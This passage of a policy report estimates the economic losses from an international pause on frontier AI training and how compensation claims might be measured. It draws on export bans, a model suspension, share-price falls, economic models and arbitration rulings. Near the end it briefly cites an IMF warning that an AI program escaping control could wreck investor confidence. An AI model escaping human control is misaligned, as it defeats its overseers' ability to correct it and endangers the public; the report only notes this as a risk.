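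Sales might also recover more fully after a worldwide pause than Nvidia's did in China. Chinese suppliers could win customers while Nvidia was shut out, and the government wanted Chinese companies to buy from them. If every chip maker had to stop, none could take the others' customers.

### ASML's sales to China

The Dutch government has never licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2024 it has also blocked shipments of some of the company's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which use an older technology. ASML forecast in January 2024 that the newer limits would affect 10 to 15 percent of its China sales. Those sales were €7.3 billion in 2023, so the limits would affect about €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion a year.

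ASML's China sales nevertheless rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. Chinese chip makers bought older machines that were still permitted, and some probably bought early because they expected tighter rules. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders, which it could fill when customers elsewhere delayed theirs. The permitted sales to China therefore offset both the sales lost to the ban and those delayed by other customers.

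Chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States bought the EUV machines that ASML could not sell to China. ASML had no reason to write off its stock, because EUV machines, unlike the H20, are not made for one country. Its expected sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026 are more than 50% above its 2024 sales of €28.3 billion. ASML may still have lost income, because it could have expanded sooner or charged more if it had had Chinese buyers, but its accounts are not enough to work out how much.

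ASML's experience is a poor guide to a growth cap or production stop, because chip factories everywhere would need fewer new machines at the same time and ASML could not make up the lost sales elsewhere. It does show that buyers may rush to order before a restriction begins. Suppose a toolmaker normally sells 100 machines a year, but sells 130 in the year before a pause and 20 in its first year. Sales in that first year are 80 below normal, but customers had bought 30 of those machines early, so the toolmaker has lost only 50 sales so far. A fund that began counting on the day the treaty took effect would put the loss at 80.

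### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer but kept its other models running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that access returned on July 1.

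There is no reliable figure for the lost revenue, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $11.5 billion, or $126 million a day. If every customer of every model had stopped paying for 19 days, it would have lost $2.4 billion. The real loss was almost certainly much smaller. If the two models brought in half the revenue and half of their users' work moved to Anthropic's other models, the loss was about $0.6 billion. Monthly subscriptions would have reduced it further, since many subscribers will put up with a worse model for three weeks.

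Anthropic still had to pay for its computing, so its lost margin would have been close to its lost revenue. But it could have used the idle machines for research or its other models. Some customers may have gone to OpenAI or Google, and what those companies gained would reduce the world's net loss but not Anthropic's.

The interruption did no visible lasting damage to Anthropic. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the following quarter, although it might have grown faster otherwise. A longer shutdown would have given customers more time to rebuild their products around a competitor's model.

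The order interrupted inference on finished models, which a training-only pause would allow. The episode is therefore more relevant to a treaty that also requires approval for deployment, such as PauseAI's proposal. It also shows how a narrow order can cause a broad loss. The government restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from its other users. A training ban would also cause a broad loss if inspectors could not tell inference from training.

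### The November 2026 fall in technology shares

On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, American shares lost about $3 trillion, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a figure of almost $2.5 trillion for technology shares. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a* (2026) reported that, during the trading day, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion. Nvidia fell 9 percent, AMD 15 percent and the AI cloud company CoreWeave 12 percent.

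Many reports attributed the market fall to expected regulation. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links it to the local votes against data centers, and Gioino links it to fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause construction. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari planned a pause on advanced AI development, in addition to the data-center moratorium that Sanders wanted.

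Scott's *$3 Trillion Wipeout Exposes Cracks In The AI Profit Story* (2026) puts more weight on weak AI profits. On October 30, before the election, EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026) cited an estimate that Nasdaq-listed shares had already lost about $2 trillion since the start of the month, as investors questioned whether AI spending would pay off.

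The timing partly supports both sides. The fall came soon after the votes, but shares had risen strongly the day before, when most of the results were already known. The pattern of losses is also ambiguous, because chip makers and AI clouds fell hardest, and both construction limits and weak demand would hurt them. CoreWeave's fall is slightly better evidence for weak demand or financing trouble, because a limit on new data centers should make existing ones more valuable. But CoreWeave also planned to grow, and a building pause would hinder that.

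Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If companies would have spent $1 trillion on all the expected capacity, losing 30 percent of it would cut spending by $300 billion, a tenth of the fall in share values. Investors must therefore have feared limits that lasted much longer, lower profits on the data centers that companies still built, or both. The elections probably set off the fall, and existing doubts about AI profits probably made it larger.

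### Why share prices are a poor measure of loss

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while a pause may interrupt only a few of them. A company that earns $10 a year indefinitely is worth $100 if investors want a 10 percent return. If a pause removes the next two years of profit and profits then recover fully, the company's value falls by about $17. If investors instead become nervous and demand a 12 percent return, its value also falls by about $17, even though its profits are unchanged. A claims body could not tell from the share price alone which of these had happened.

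Nvidia's fall shows that a drop in market value can exceed a year's lost profit. The company paid an average of about $209 a share to buy back its own stock from May to July, a price that valued it at roughly $5 trillion. A 9 percent fall from that value would be $450 billion, more than the $322 billion of gross profit it could lose if production stopped completely for a year.

Share prices also reflect losses that may never happen. If investors see a 20 percent chance of a pause that would cut a share's value from $100 to $50, its price should fall by $10. It should fall another $40 if governments then agree to the pause, or regain the $10 if they drop the idea. A fund that measured only the fall on the day of the treaty would miss the first $10. If the fund instead paid for the November fall, it would compensate shareholders for a pause that did not take place.

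Adding up different companies' falls in market value would create further errors. In July Nvidia held about $94 billion of shares in other companies, so a fall in the value of one of those companies would be counted twice, once in its own market value and again in Nvidia's. The market total also includes companies with little connection to accelerators. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies of all kinds, fell 4.4 percent.

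Twelve days after the fall, Nvidia reported record sales and forecast still higher ones. The sales came from a quarter that ended before the election, but the forecast was new and showed no sign of large-scale order cancellations.

A market fall can still cause real losses, mainly by making borrowing more expensive. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record on November 5. If a company has to refinance $10 billion and lenders want two percentage points more in interest, it pays an extra $200 million a year. Companies could lose money this way while governments were still negotiating a pause, and they could prove the amount from their loan agreements.

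## Economic models of a pause

The November fall in share prices reflected both fear of a pause and doubts about AI profits. In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the Plan A scenario, published a model on the blog Bayesian Investor to try to isolate the effect of an actual pause. One of its results is $111.9 trillion in lost AI revenue, about nine tenths of annual world output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other forecasters have modeled a related event, a collapse in AI investment, and estimate losses closer to 1 percent of world output.

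### McCluskey's pause

In the model, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear arms and regulate it accordingly. An international agency then restricts the most powerful data centers for two years from the start of 2028. The limit roughly matches the best AI released in 2026.

The pause cuts spending on training by 90 percent. This makes computing cheaper, so customers buy more inference, which replaces part of the lost revenue. Because enforcement is imperfect, AI still improves at a fifth of its former pace. Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent because regulators cannot always tell it from forbidden research. Training resumes in 2030, but moderate regulation holds progress to half the unregulated rate. This scenario is close to the training-only pause, since factories can keep making chips.

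Share prices depend on investors' expectations, which change in two ways. Investors expect slower growth, but they also expect interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent, and lower rates make future profits worth more today. McCluskey also includes a brief overreaction, in which nervous investors sell and lenders call in loans secured on shares.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
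|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |
| **S&P 500** | **$72 trillion** | **27.8%** | **17.6%** |

The immediate fall is $20.0 trillion, of which $7.3 trillion is recovered within a year. A fund that paid claims based on the first day's prices would also cover the $7.3 trillion that is later recovered. McCluskey wrote the model partly to guide personal investments and calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary".

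### Where the $111.9 trillion comes from

The $111.9 trillion is a present value covering the years to 2040, so a dollar of later revenue counts for less than a dollar now.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $0 |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
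| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.42 trillion | $7.39 trillion | $25.03 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.55 trillion | $25.97 trillion | $174.57 trillion |

Revenue falls by only $19 billion when the pause begins, from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028. The other $585 billion of the 2028 gap between revenue with and without the pause is growth that the industry would have had.

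The gaps for 2028 and 2029, the two years of the pause, total $1.8 trillion, less than 2 percent of the headline figure. Before discounting, the gaps for all thirteen years total $543 trillion, more than half of it from 2039 and 2040. The headline figure implies a discount rate of about 18 percent a year, counting from 2028. At 11 percent, the same gaps would be worth about $195 trillion.

The losses in later years are so large because of two assumptions. The first is that after the pause, revenue grows each year at about 65 percent of the rate it would have had, so it falls further behind every year. The second is that revenue would have grown extremely fast without a pause. The table shows how the undiscounted total changes when one assumption changes.

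| Assumption | Total gap, 2028–2040 |
|---|---|
| McCluskey's median | $543 trillion |
| Revenue grows at the full no-pause rate from 2030, but from its lower level | $327 trillion |
| Revenue without a pause would have grown by only 20 percent a year | $36 trillion |
| Revenue returns to its no-pause level in 2030 | $1.8 trillion |

McCluskey assumes that economic growth without a pause would gradually rise to 30 percent a year by 2040. This is a guess at what markets will predict in 2028, not a personal forecast. The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). If growth continued at that rate, the world economy would produce about $190 trillion in 2040 at today's prices, which is less than AI revenue alone in McCluskey's model.

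Official estimates of what AI will add are also much lower. The OECD says AI could raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, suggests in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that AI could add about half a percentage point to yearly growth over the next decade. AI has improved so quickly that these institutions may well be too cautious, but a fund that had to pay claims in 2030 could not yet check whether a forecast for 2040 was right.

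The model's summary also lists an implied loss of $839.5 trillion in the AI sector's market value, although the model values the whole sector at $37 trillion before the pause. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the $20.0 trillion fall is the more usable result. The $111.9 trillion could not serve as a claim for lost margin either, because it is revenue rather than profit.

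### Why a longer pause barely changes the result

McCluskey varied the main assumptions to see how much each one affects the immediate fall in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Values tried | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1, 2 or 4 years | 27.5%, 27.8%, 29.6% |
| How much AI drives economic growth | low, medium, high | 22.5%, 27.8%, 31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training | low, medium, high | 22.2%, 27.8%, 31.2% |
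| Rate of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75%, 50%, 30% | 24.5%, 27.8%, 30.3% |
| Yearly growth in available computing | 40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80% | 24.1%, 27.8%, 30.8% |

Lengthening the pause from one year to four adds only 2.1 percentage points to the fall in share prices. Most of the profits that support those prices come after the pause, and the model applies the same regulation to those years however long the pause lasts. The extra years of pause also come early, when AI revenue is small compared with what the model projects for the 2030s. Extrapolating the results to a zero-length pause gives a fall of about 27 percent, so nearly all of the fall comes from the expected regulation afterward and the brief overreaction.

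A claim for lost margin, by contrast, would grow with each year of a pause. If a production stop cost Nvidia $322 billion of gross profit a year, the loss would reach about $1.3 trillion in four years, before deducting any orders that returned. The model's share prices are therefore almost no help in estimating how claims would grow with the length of a pause.

The estimate changes more when two assumptions vary together. The S&P 500 falls by 18.9 percent if AI is less central to growth and needs less new training, and by 35.9 percent in the opposite case. Some evidence supports the assumption that AI needs less new training. The OECD found that less than 10 percent of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most companies using AI have not yet reorganized their work around it. Existing models could therefore raise productivity for some time without new training.

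### Forecasts of a fall in AI investment

Even without a treaty, the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and then fall by about 10 percent in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). The forecast rests on a calculation by its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, that AI companies' yearly revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify current spending plans.

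The effect on the United States is small. Rising AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, so a slowdown would remove about that much. The 10 percent fall might lower GDP by 0.1 percent. Redwood also expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 12 percent below its early November 2026 level, which would reduce consumer spending. Even so, Capital Economics does not expect a recession.

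Asian suppliers would suffer more. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about 3 percentage points lower in Taiwan and 1 point lower in South Korea, with further losses in 2028.

Trade explains most of this difference. When an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, US investment and US imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so US GDP stays the same, while Taiwan's rises by the value its factories added. If the company cancels the order, Taiwan loses that output and US GDP hardly changes. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips have offset much of the recent rise in US technology investment.

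A claim based on GDP would favor Taiwan much more than one based on profits, because Taiwan's chip companies earn less than Nvidia or SK hynix but make up a large part of a small economy.

The US forecast is also mild because data centers take years to build. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Stephen Brown, another of the firm's economists, expects developers to finish current projects as long as customers keep buying AI services. This would probably hold under a training-only pause, but it would not if a treaty banned construction or chip production.

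A strict growth cap would also cut investment by much more than 10 percent. If the effect on GDP grew in proportion to the cut, a 60 percent fall in investment would reduce US GDP by about 0.6 percent. The effect could be larger, because a sudden fall might frighten lenders and investors.

In a survey reported in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists most often expected the next US recession to start in 2029 or later, and considered a collapse in AI spending its most likely cause.

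### Scenarios of a crash

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of what a crash would do. In its scenario "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues", investors conclude that AI will raise productivity less than they had hoped. Total US investment falls 3 percent below the forecast, which undoes the recent rise in technology spending but does not end AI investment. Share prices fall by 20 percent in the United States and 15 percent elsewhere, and borrowing becomes more expensive.

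| Part of the scenario | Effect on world output |
|---|---|
| Lower AI investment | −0.2% to −0.3% |
| Lower share prices and higher borrowing costs for companies | −0.6% to −0.7% |
| Higher long-term interest rates on government debt and a weaker dollar | about −0.3% |
| **Total in 2026** | **−1.2%** |

Output ends up 1.5 percent below the forecast in the US, 1 percent below in the euro area and 0.3 percent below in China. About a quarter of the world's loss comes directly from lower AI investment. The rest comes through financial markets, and much of it falls on shops, builders and other businesses outside the chip industry. Those businesses would struggle to prove that a treaty had caused their losses.

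In January 2026, the IMF estimated that an AI correction would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points, according to fnnews (2026). By October, its worst-case scenario lowered 2028 growth by up to 1.3 points, according to ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the Wall Street Journal. The IMF stresses that this scenario is not a forecast. The January and October scenarios differ in design, so the increase does not measure how much riskier AI investment has become.

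In December the OECD published a scenario in which world growth is 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). The scenario is a poor guide to the cost of a pause because it combines a fall in share prices with persistently high energy prices, which a pause would not cause.

A Bloomberg scenario comes closer to a growth cap, because data-center investment temporarily stops. US shares also fall by 20 percent, uncertainty rises sharply, and borrowing costs rise for risky borrowers. World GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and the US economy almost stops growing. 冯 (2026) reports these results in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

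Asia's exposure depends on how far spending falls. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, tested a scenario in which AI investment growth returns to its 2024 rate. The region's growth would fall from an expected 4.1 percent in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027, according to *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026). Outside the pandemic, that would be its weakest growth since the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

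Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, says Asia would have no trouble if US AI capex reached $1.2 trillion in 2027 instead of the expected $1.4 trillion, but that a plunge to between $300 billion and $400 billion would be a major challenge (ifeng's *大摩首席经济学家* (2026)). Ahya considers such a plunge a remote possibility. A treaty could cause one, however, since a 60 percent cut from $1.4 trillion would leave $560 billion.

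In most of these scenarios, AI earns less than investors hoped, so existing data centers lose value. In a pause, however, customers may want as much AI as before while governments limit the supply, so existing data centers could hold their value or even gain. That would soften the fall in share prices, which causes most of the damage in the IMF's scenario.

### GDP, share values and claims

The estimates range from a few hundred billion dollars to more than $100 trillion, partly because they measure different things. Annual GDP includes one year's wages and profits, while share values reflect profits from that year and all later years. Both measures include more than a claim for compensation would.

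Suppose a one-year pause cancels $100 of orders at a chip maker, and half of those orders return later. The chip maker saves $25 that it would have paid its suppliers, who find other work worth $15. The chip maker's shares fall 30 percent from $1,500, partly because investors expect stricter rules after the pause.

| Measure | Loss | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| GDP in the year of the pause | $85 | $75 of the chip maker's profit and $10 of suppliers' income |
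| Value of the chip maker's shares | $450 | Lower expected profits in all later years |
| Chip maker's claim | $37.50 | $75 of lost margin, minus $37.50 on returning orders |

The share loss is twelve times the claim, although both result from the same treaty. The difference would be just as large if the investors were entirely right about the stricter rules, because a fund that covers losses from a one-year pause does not cover profits lost to later regulation.

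GDP can also leave out losses that belong in a claim. If a data-center owner writes accelerators down from $50 to zero, GDP does not fall by $50, because the machines were included in GDP the year they were bought. GDP falls only if the owner then provides fewer services. Conversely, a job loss at a packaging plant lowers GDP, but a chip maker cannot include it in its claim.

A fall in share values affects GDP, but consumers cut their spending by only a small fraction of the loss. Econbrowser's article on an AI reversal cites an estimate that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose. A $3 trillion fall would therefore cut spending by about $81 billion, and McCluskey's $20.0 trillion by about $540 billion. Adding the share loss to the GDP loss would count some lost profits twice.

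### Harms that a pause might prevent

All these published estimates count the costs of a pause without subtracting the harm it might prevent, such as accidents, cyberattacks or job losses. Supporters of a pause can fairly object to this omission.

In McCluskey's model, governments stop training because AI has displaced workers and caused alarming accidents. In the version without a pause, the same technology raises economic growth to 30 percent, with no deduction for further accidents. This omission is especially awkward because accidents are part of the reason for the pause. The model does include some benefits of a pause, such as lower interest rates and less competition for the resources that robotics needs.

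The OECD has estimated the cost of some possible accidents. A serious AI failure in the United States, such as a faulty system inside widely used software or an AI-driven attack on infrastructure, could cost $11 billion to $85 billion, according to 冯. If a two-year pause prevented one such failure a year, it would save $22 billion to $170 billion. A training-only pause might prevent fewer, because existing models could still cause failures.

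A pause might also prevent the kind of crash that the IMF modeled. The IMF warns that an AI program escaping control, or a devastating AI-driven cyberattack, could destroy investors' confidence. The IMF's worst case would then belong partly in the no-treaty baseline.

The largest possible benefit of a pause, a lower chance of disaster, is also the hardest to value. If a pause lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that destroyed a year's world output, the expected saving would be about $1.2 trillion, close to the total loss in Bloomberg's scenario. But there is no agreed estimate of that probability, and it could be far higher or lower.

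GDP also makes some savings look like losses. It counts $100 spent on a data center as $100 of output even if the building never earns the money back. If a pause cancels a project that would have failed, GDP falls even though the owner is better off.

Compensation depends partly on who would have borne the harm that a pause prevents. If a developer avoids paying $10 billion in damages for an accident, a fund could deduct that amount from the developer's claim. Most of the harm, however, would have fallen on the public. Preventing it gives governments a reason to accept the cost of a pause, but does not offset Nvidia's or ASML's lost sales.

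## Court and tribunal rulings: which losses have been paid

Courts and tribunals usually make a state pay when it seizes property or breaks a specific promise, but seldom for profits that companies lose to a lawful safety ban. A frontier training pause that governments agreed to by treaty and enforced fairly would look more like a safety ban than a seizure, so the treaty itself would have to provide for most compensation.

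### Payments that states owe and payments they agree to

A constitution or investment treaty already in force can legally require a state to pay for losses, and a court can enforce that duty against the government's will. In an investment treaty, states promise to protect each other's investors. Governments negotiating a pause can also agree to pay for losses that no court would recognize. They can choose any formula for these payments. Several existing treaty funds, for example, pay only incremental cost.

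States sometimes pay compensation without accepting that they are legally required to. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite crashed in Canada, and Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the radioactive debris. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half the claim, without admitting responsibility, according to a legal commentary published by the United Nations. Such settlements show what governments are willing to pay but are weak evidence of what the law requires.

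The type of claim also affects who controls the money. When a state claims for a company's loss under international law, the claim belongs to the state, and the company's loss only helps to measure it. The Dutch government could give up a claim for ASML's losses in exchange for something else, and ASML would have to rely on Dutch law for any compensation.

### Full reparation and the proof of lost profits

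The most generous standard comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1928 judgment in *Case Concerning The Factory At Chorzów*. Poland had taken over a German-owned factory in Upper Silesia, in breach of a convention between the two countries. The court held that a state must undo the effects of an illegal act as fully as it can, leaving the victim about as well off as if the act had never happened. If Poland had been entitled to take the factory and had only failed to pay for it, compensation would have been limited to the factory's value when Poland took it, plus interest.

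Suppose a factory is worth $100 when a state seizes it and $130 when a court rules three years later, and would have earned $40 in between. The lower standard gives $115 at 5 percent simple interest, while full reparation gives $170. The gap is much smaller for short-lived equipment, because its price already reflects most of what it is expected to earn. If an accelerator's value would have fallen from $100 to $30 over the three years while it earned $90, full reparation gives $120 and the lower standard still gives $115.

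Claimants can recover lost profits only if they can prove them. Article 36 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, covers loss of profits "insofar as it is established". According to the UN commentary on the articles, tribunals award lost profits less often than losses already suffered. They have awarded them mainly where a contract, or sometimes a long history of dealings, made the income reasonably certain. Tribunals also prefer to value a company's assets rather than its forecast income, partly because compensating for both a business and its future profits can count the same money twice.

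The rules on full reparation deal with the consequences of unlawful acts. Paparinskis (2024), in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, separates them from the rules on compensation for harm caused by lawful conduct. If the United States and the Netherlands both agree to a pause, neither wrongs the other by carrying it out. Full reparation could still apply if a member seized a foreign company's data center in breach of an investment treaty, or if members unlawfully forced the pause on a country that had not joined. Investors might keep their rights under older treaties even after their home states agree to a pause, so the pause treaty should specify which obligations prevail.

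The rules give little help with details such as the useful life of an accelerator. Shao's *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing* criticizes them as thin and abstract. The International Law Commission is re-examining the rules and took up a first report in 2026, so negotiators may eventually have more detailed guidance.

### Two bans that states did not have to pay for

In investment arbitration, a foreign company sues the state where it has invested, under a treaty between that state and the company's home state. Nvidia is American, so it could not sue the United States this way. SK hynix, a South Korean company, could claim for a factory it owned in the United States if a treaty covered the factory, but probably not for chips it exported there.

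In *Methanex v. US, Final Award* (2005), a Canadian producer of methanol sought about $970 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) after California banned MTBE, a gasoline additive made with methanol that had polluted the state's water. The tribunal rejected the claim, holding that a state need not compensate investors for a non-discriminatory rule that serves a public purpose and follows due process, unless it had specifically promised them not to make such a rule. California had made no such promise, and Methanex had entered a market in which governments were known to ban harmful chemicals.

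Methanex also claimed for lost market share. The tribunal accepted that market share can add to the value of a business that a state takes over completely, but doubted that a company could claim for it separately. That doubt would be a serious obstacle to a claim for Nvidia's expected sales.

The tribunal also decided it had no jurisdiction, because the MTBE ban did not "relate to" a company that supplied an ingredient. A memory maker could face the same problem under a training-only pause, which regulates what developers do with their chips. It would have a better case under a production stop that named HBM. The jurisdiction ruling slightly weakens the rest of the award as a precedent, since the tribunal could have dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban required payment.

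In *Chemtura v. Canada*, an American company challenged Canada's ban on lindane, a pesticide used to treat seeds. A United Nations database entry, UNCTAD's *Chemtura v. Canada*, lists $100 million for the case. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, the tribunal held in 2010 that Canada had not substantially deprived Chemtura of its investment, because lindane was only a small part of its Canadian subsidiary's business. The tribunal also found the ban a valid use of Canada's police powers, a state's authority to protect health, safety and the environment.

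Lindane products had made up about 10 percent of the subsidiary's sales, and the company stayed in control of the business. By that test, Nvidia would have a stronger case than ASML, because a much larger share of its sales depends on AI. But the tribunal declined to set a percentage, and noted that a state might completely expropriate one building or line of business even if the owner had many others. Nvidia would also have to overcome the finding on police powers.

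Neither award binds later tribunals, and an earlier NAFTA tribunal took a broader view. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), the tribunal said that expropriation could include incidental interference that deprived an owner of a significant part of the economic benefit it could reasonably expect. Mexico had to pay about $17 million after local authorities blocked a waste site. Federal officials had assured Metalclad that it could go ahead, so the outcome also fits the exception for specific promises in *Methanex*.

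### Rockhopper and the price of an approved project

Rockhopper, a British oil company, won more than five times what it had paid for its investment. In 2014 it paid €36 million for the company that held the rights to explore the Ombrina Mare oil field off Italy. Italy's environment ministry approved the project in August 2015, but a law passed that December banned drilling near the coast, and the government then refused the production permit. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay €184 million, about €6.7 million for closing down the site, and interest, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *ICSID tribunal finds that Italy committed an unlawful expropriation*.

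Italy argued that the ban was a valid use of its police powers. The tribunal rejected this because the ministry had already considered the environmental issues, and Italian law then required the government to grant the permit within 15 days of the approval. The refusal therefore took away a right that Rockhopper already held, whereas Methanex had no comparable right to sell its product in California.

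The amount was high because the tribunal used a discounted cash flow valuation, which adds up the profits an owner expects and reduces them for delay and risk. Rockhopper asked for €275 million on this basis, while Italy put the field's value at €13 million. The tribunal chose €184 million, Rockhopper's own estimate from before the purchase, when the company wanted to buy cheaply and had no reason to exaggerate. IISD criticizes such valuations as too speculative for a field that had never produced oil.

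The same method could greatly increase claims for unfinished data centers. A developer that had spent $36 million on land and permits could claim $184 million if its pre-pause forecasts supported that figure. Forecasts made for lenders would be less reliable than Rockhopper's estimate, because a developer seeking a loan has an incentive to be optimistic.

Italy no longer has to pay the award. On June 2, 2025, a review committee unanimously annulled it because the tribunal was improperly constituted, according to *Insights from the Annulment for Improper Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal*. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that one arbitrator had not disclosed an earlier criminal conviction in Italy, which had been overturned. The committee did not decide whether Italy owed compensation for the ban or whether the valuation was sound. Rockhopper filed a new claim in September 2025, and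 a new tribunal was in place by April 2026 (IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026)).

Rockhopper had also bought insurance. The company said in *Unsuccessful Arbitration Annulment Outcome* (2025) that it expected to receive at least €31 million despite the annulment. It may have to repay some of this, according to AJ Bell's *Rockhopper Exploration swings to loss after 2025 arbitration blow*. A compensation fund should also ask about insurance, so that it does not pay for losses an insurer has already covered.

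In July 2026, by contrast, a tribunal dismissed all of a British gas company's claims against Slovenia and ordered the company and its subsidiary to pay €3 million toward the state's costs (Ascent Resources' *ICSID Tribunal issues Final Award*).

### Temporary bans and frustrated contracts in US law

US companies would have to rely mainly on the Takings Clause. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over, the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause covers movable goods as well as land. If the government collected accelerators, as Krueger proposes, it would probably owe their market value. But courts have made exceptions for dangerous property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without paying for the trees.

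Owners who keep their property but can no longer use it as planned have a harder case. Courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let Penn Central build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, which it owned. Judges weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the rule is more like a seizure or a general adjustment of rights for the common good. Penn Central lost, partly because it could still run the station and earn a reasonable return.

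For the two-year-old training campus described earlier, moving the equipment to inference would cost the owner about 11 to 15 percent of the remaining value, and a claim for that loss would very probably fail. A permanent shutdown would cost roughly 70 to 80 percent, but a claim for that might fail too, since the Supreme Court upheld a zoning rule in 1926 that had reportedly cut the value of some land by 75 percent. The result may also depend on who owns what. If investors own the building and a hyperscaler owns only the machines, the hyperscaler could argue that it has lost everything.

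*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) is the leading case on temporary bans. A planning agency stopped almost all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up rules to protect the water. The landowners argued that they were automatically entitled to payment because they could not build at all during the ban. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3, reasoning that the land would recover its value when the ban ended. It said courts should decide such cases under the *Penn Central* test, but added that bans of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

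Accelerators lose value faster than land. Over 32 months, a machine with a three-year life loses 89 percent of its value, and one with a six-year life loses 44 percent. A data-center owner could therefore argue that a temporary pause permanently destroys much of its property's value. The government could reply that the machines may still run inference, and that the Supreme Court has given owners of movable goods less protection against new rules than it has given landowners. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the court said that owners of such goods should know a new regulation might make them worthless.

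Cancelled contracts have even less protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had contracted to buy steel below the market price but never received it, because the government requisitioned the steel maker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court denied compensation because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. By the same reasoning, if the government seized from Nvidia an accelerator worth $100 that a cloud company had agreed to buy for $80, it would owe Nvidia up to $100 but would owe the cloud company nothing for the $20 it would have saved.

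The Supreme Court has, however, held the government liable for breaking its own contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the law. If the United States had promised a chip maker compensation for future production limits in return for building a factory, the chip maker could probably enforce that promise.

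### Dutch and South Korean rulings

In 2022, The Hague District Court rejected claims by the energy companies RWE and Uniper over a law that bans burning coal for electricity from 2030. The long transition period counted in the state's favor, but a sudden pause would give ASML no time to adjust. Dutch administrative law also allows compensation for lawful decisions that burden one company far more than others and go beyond normal business risk. ASML could argue that a refused export license met this test, but its case would be weaker if parliament banned the exports by law.

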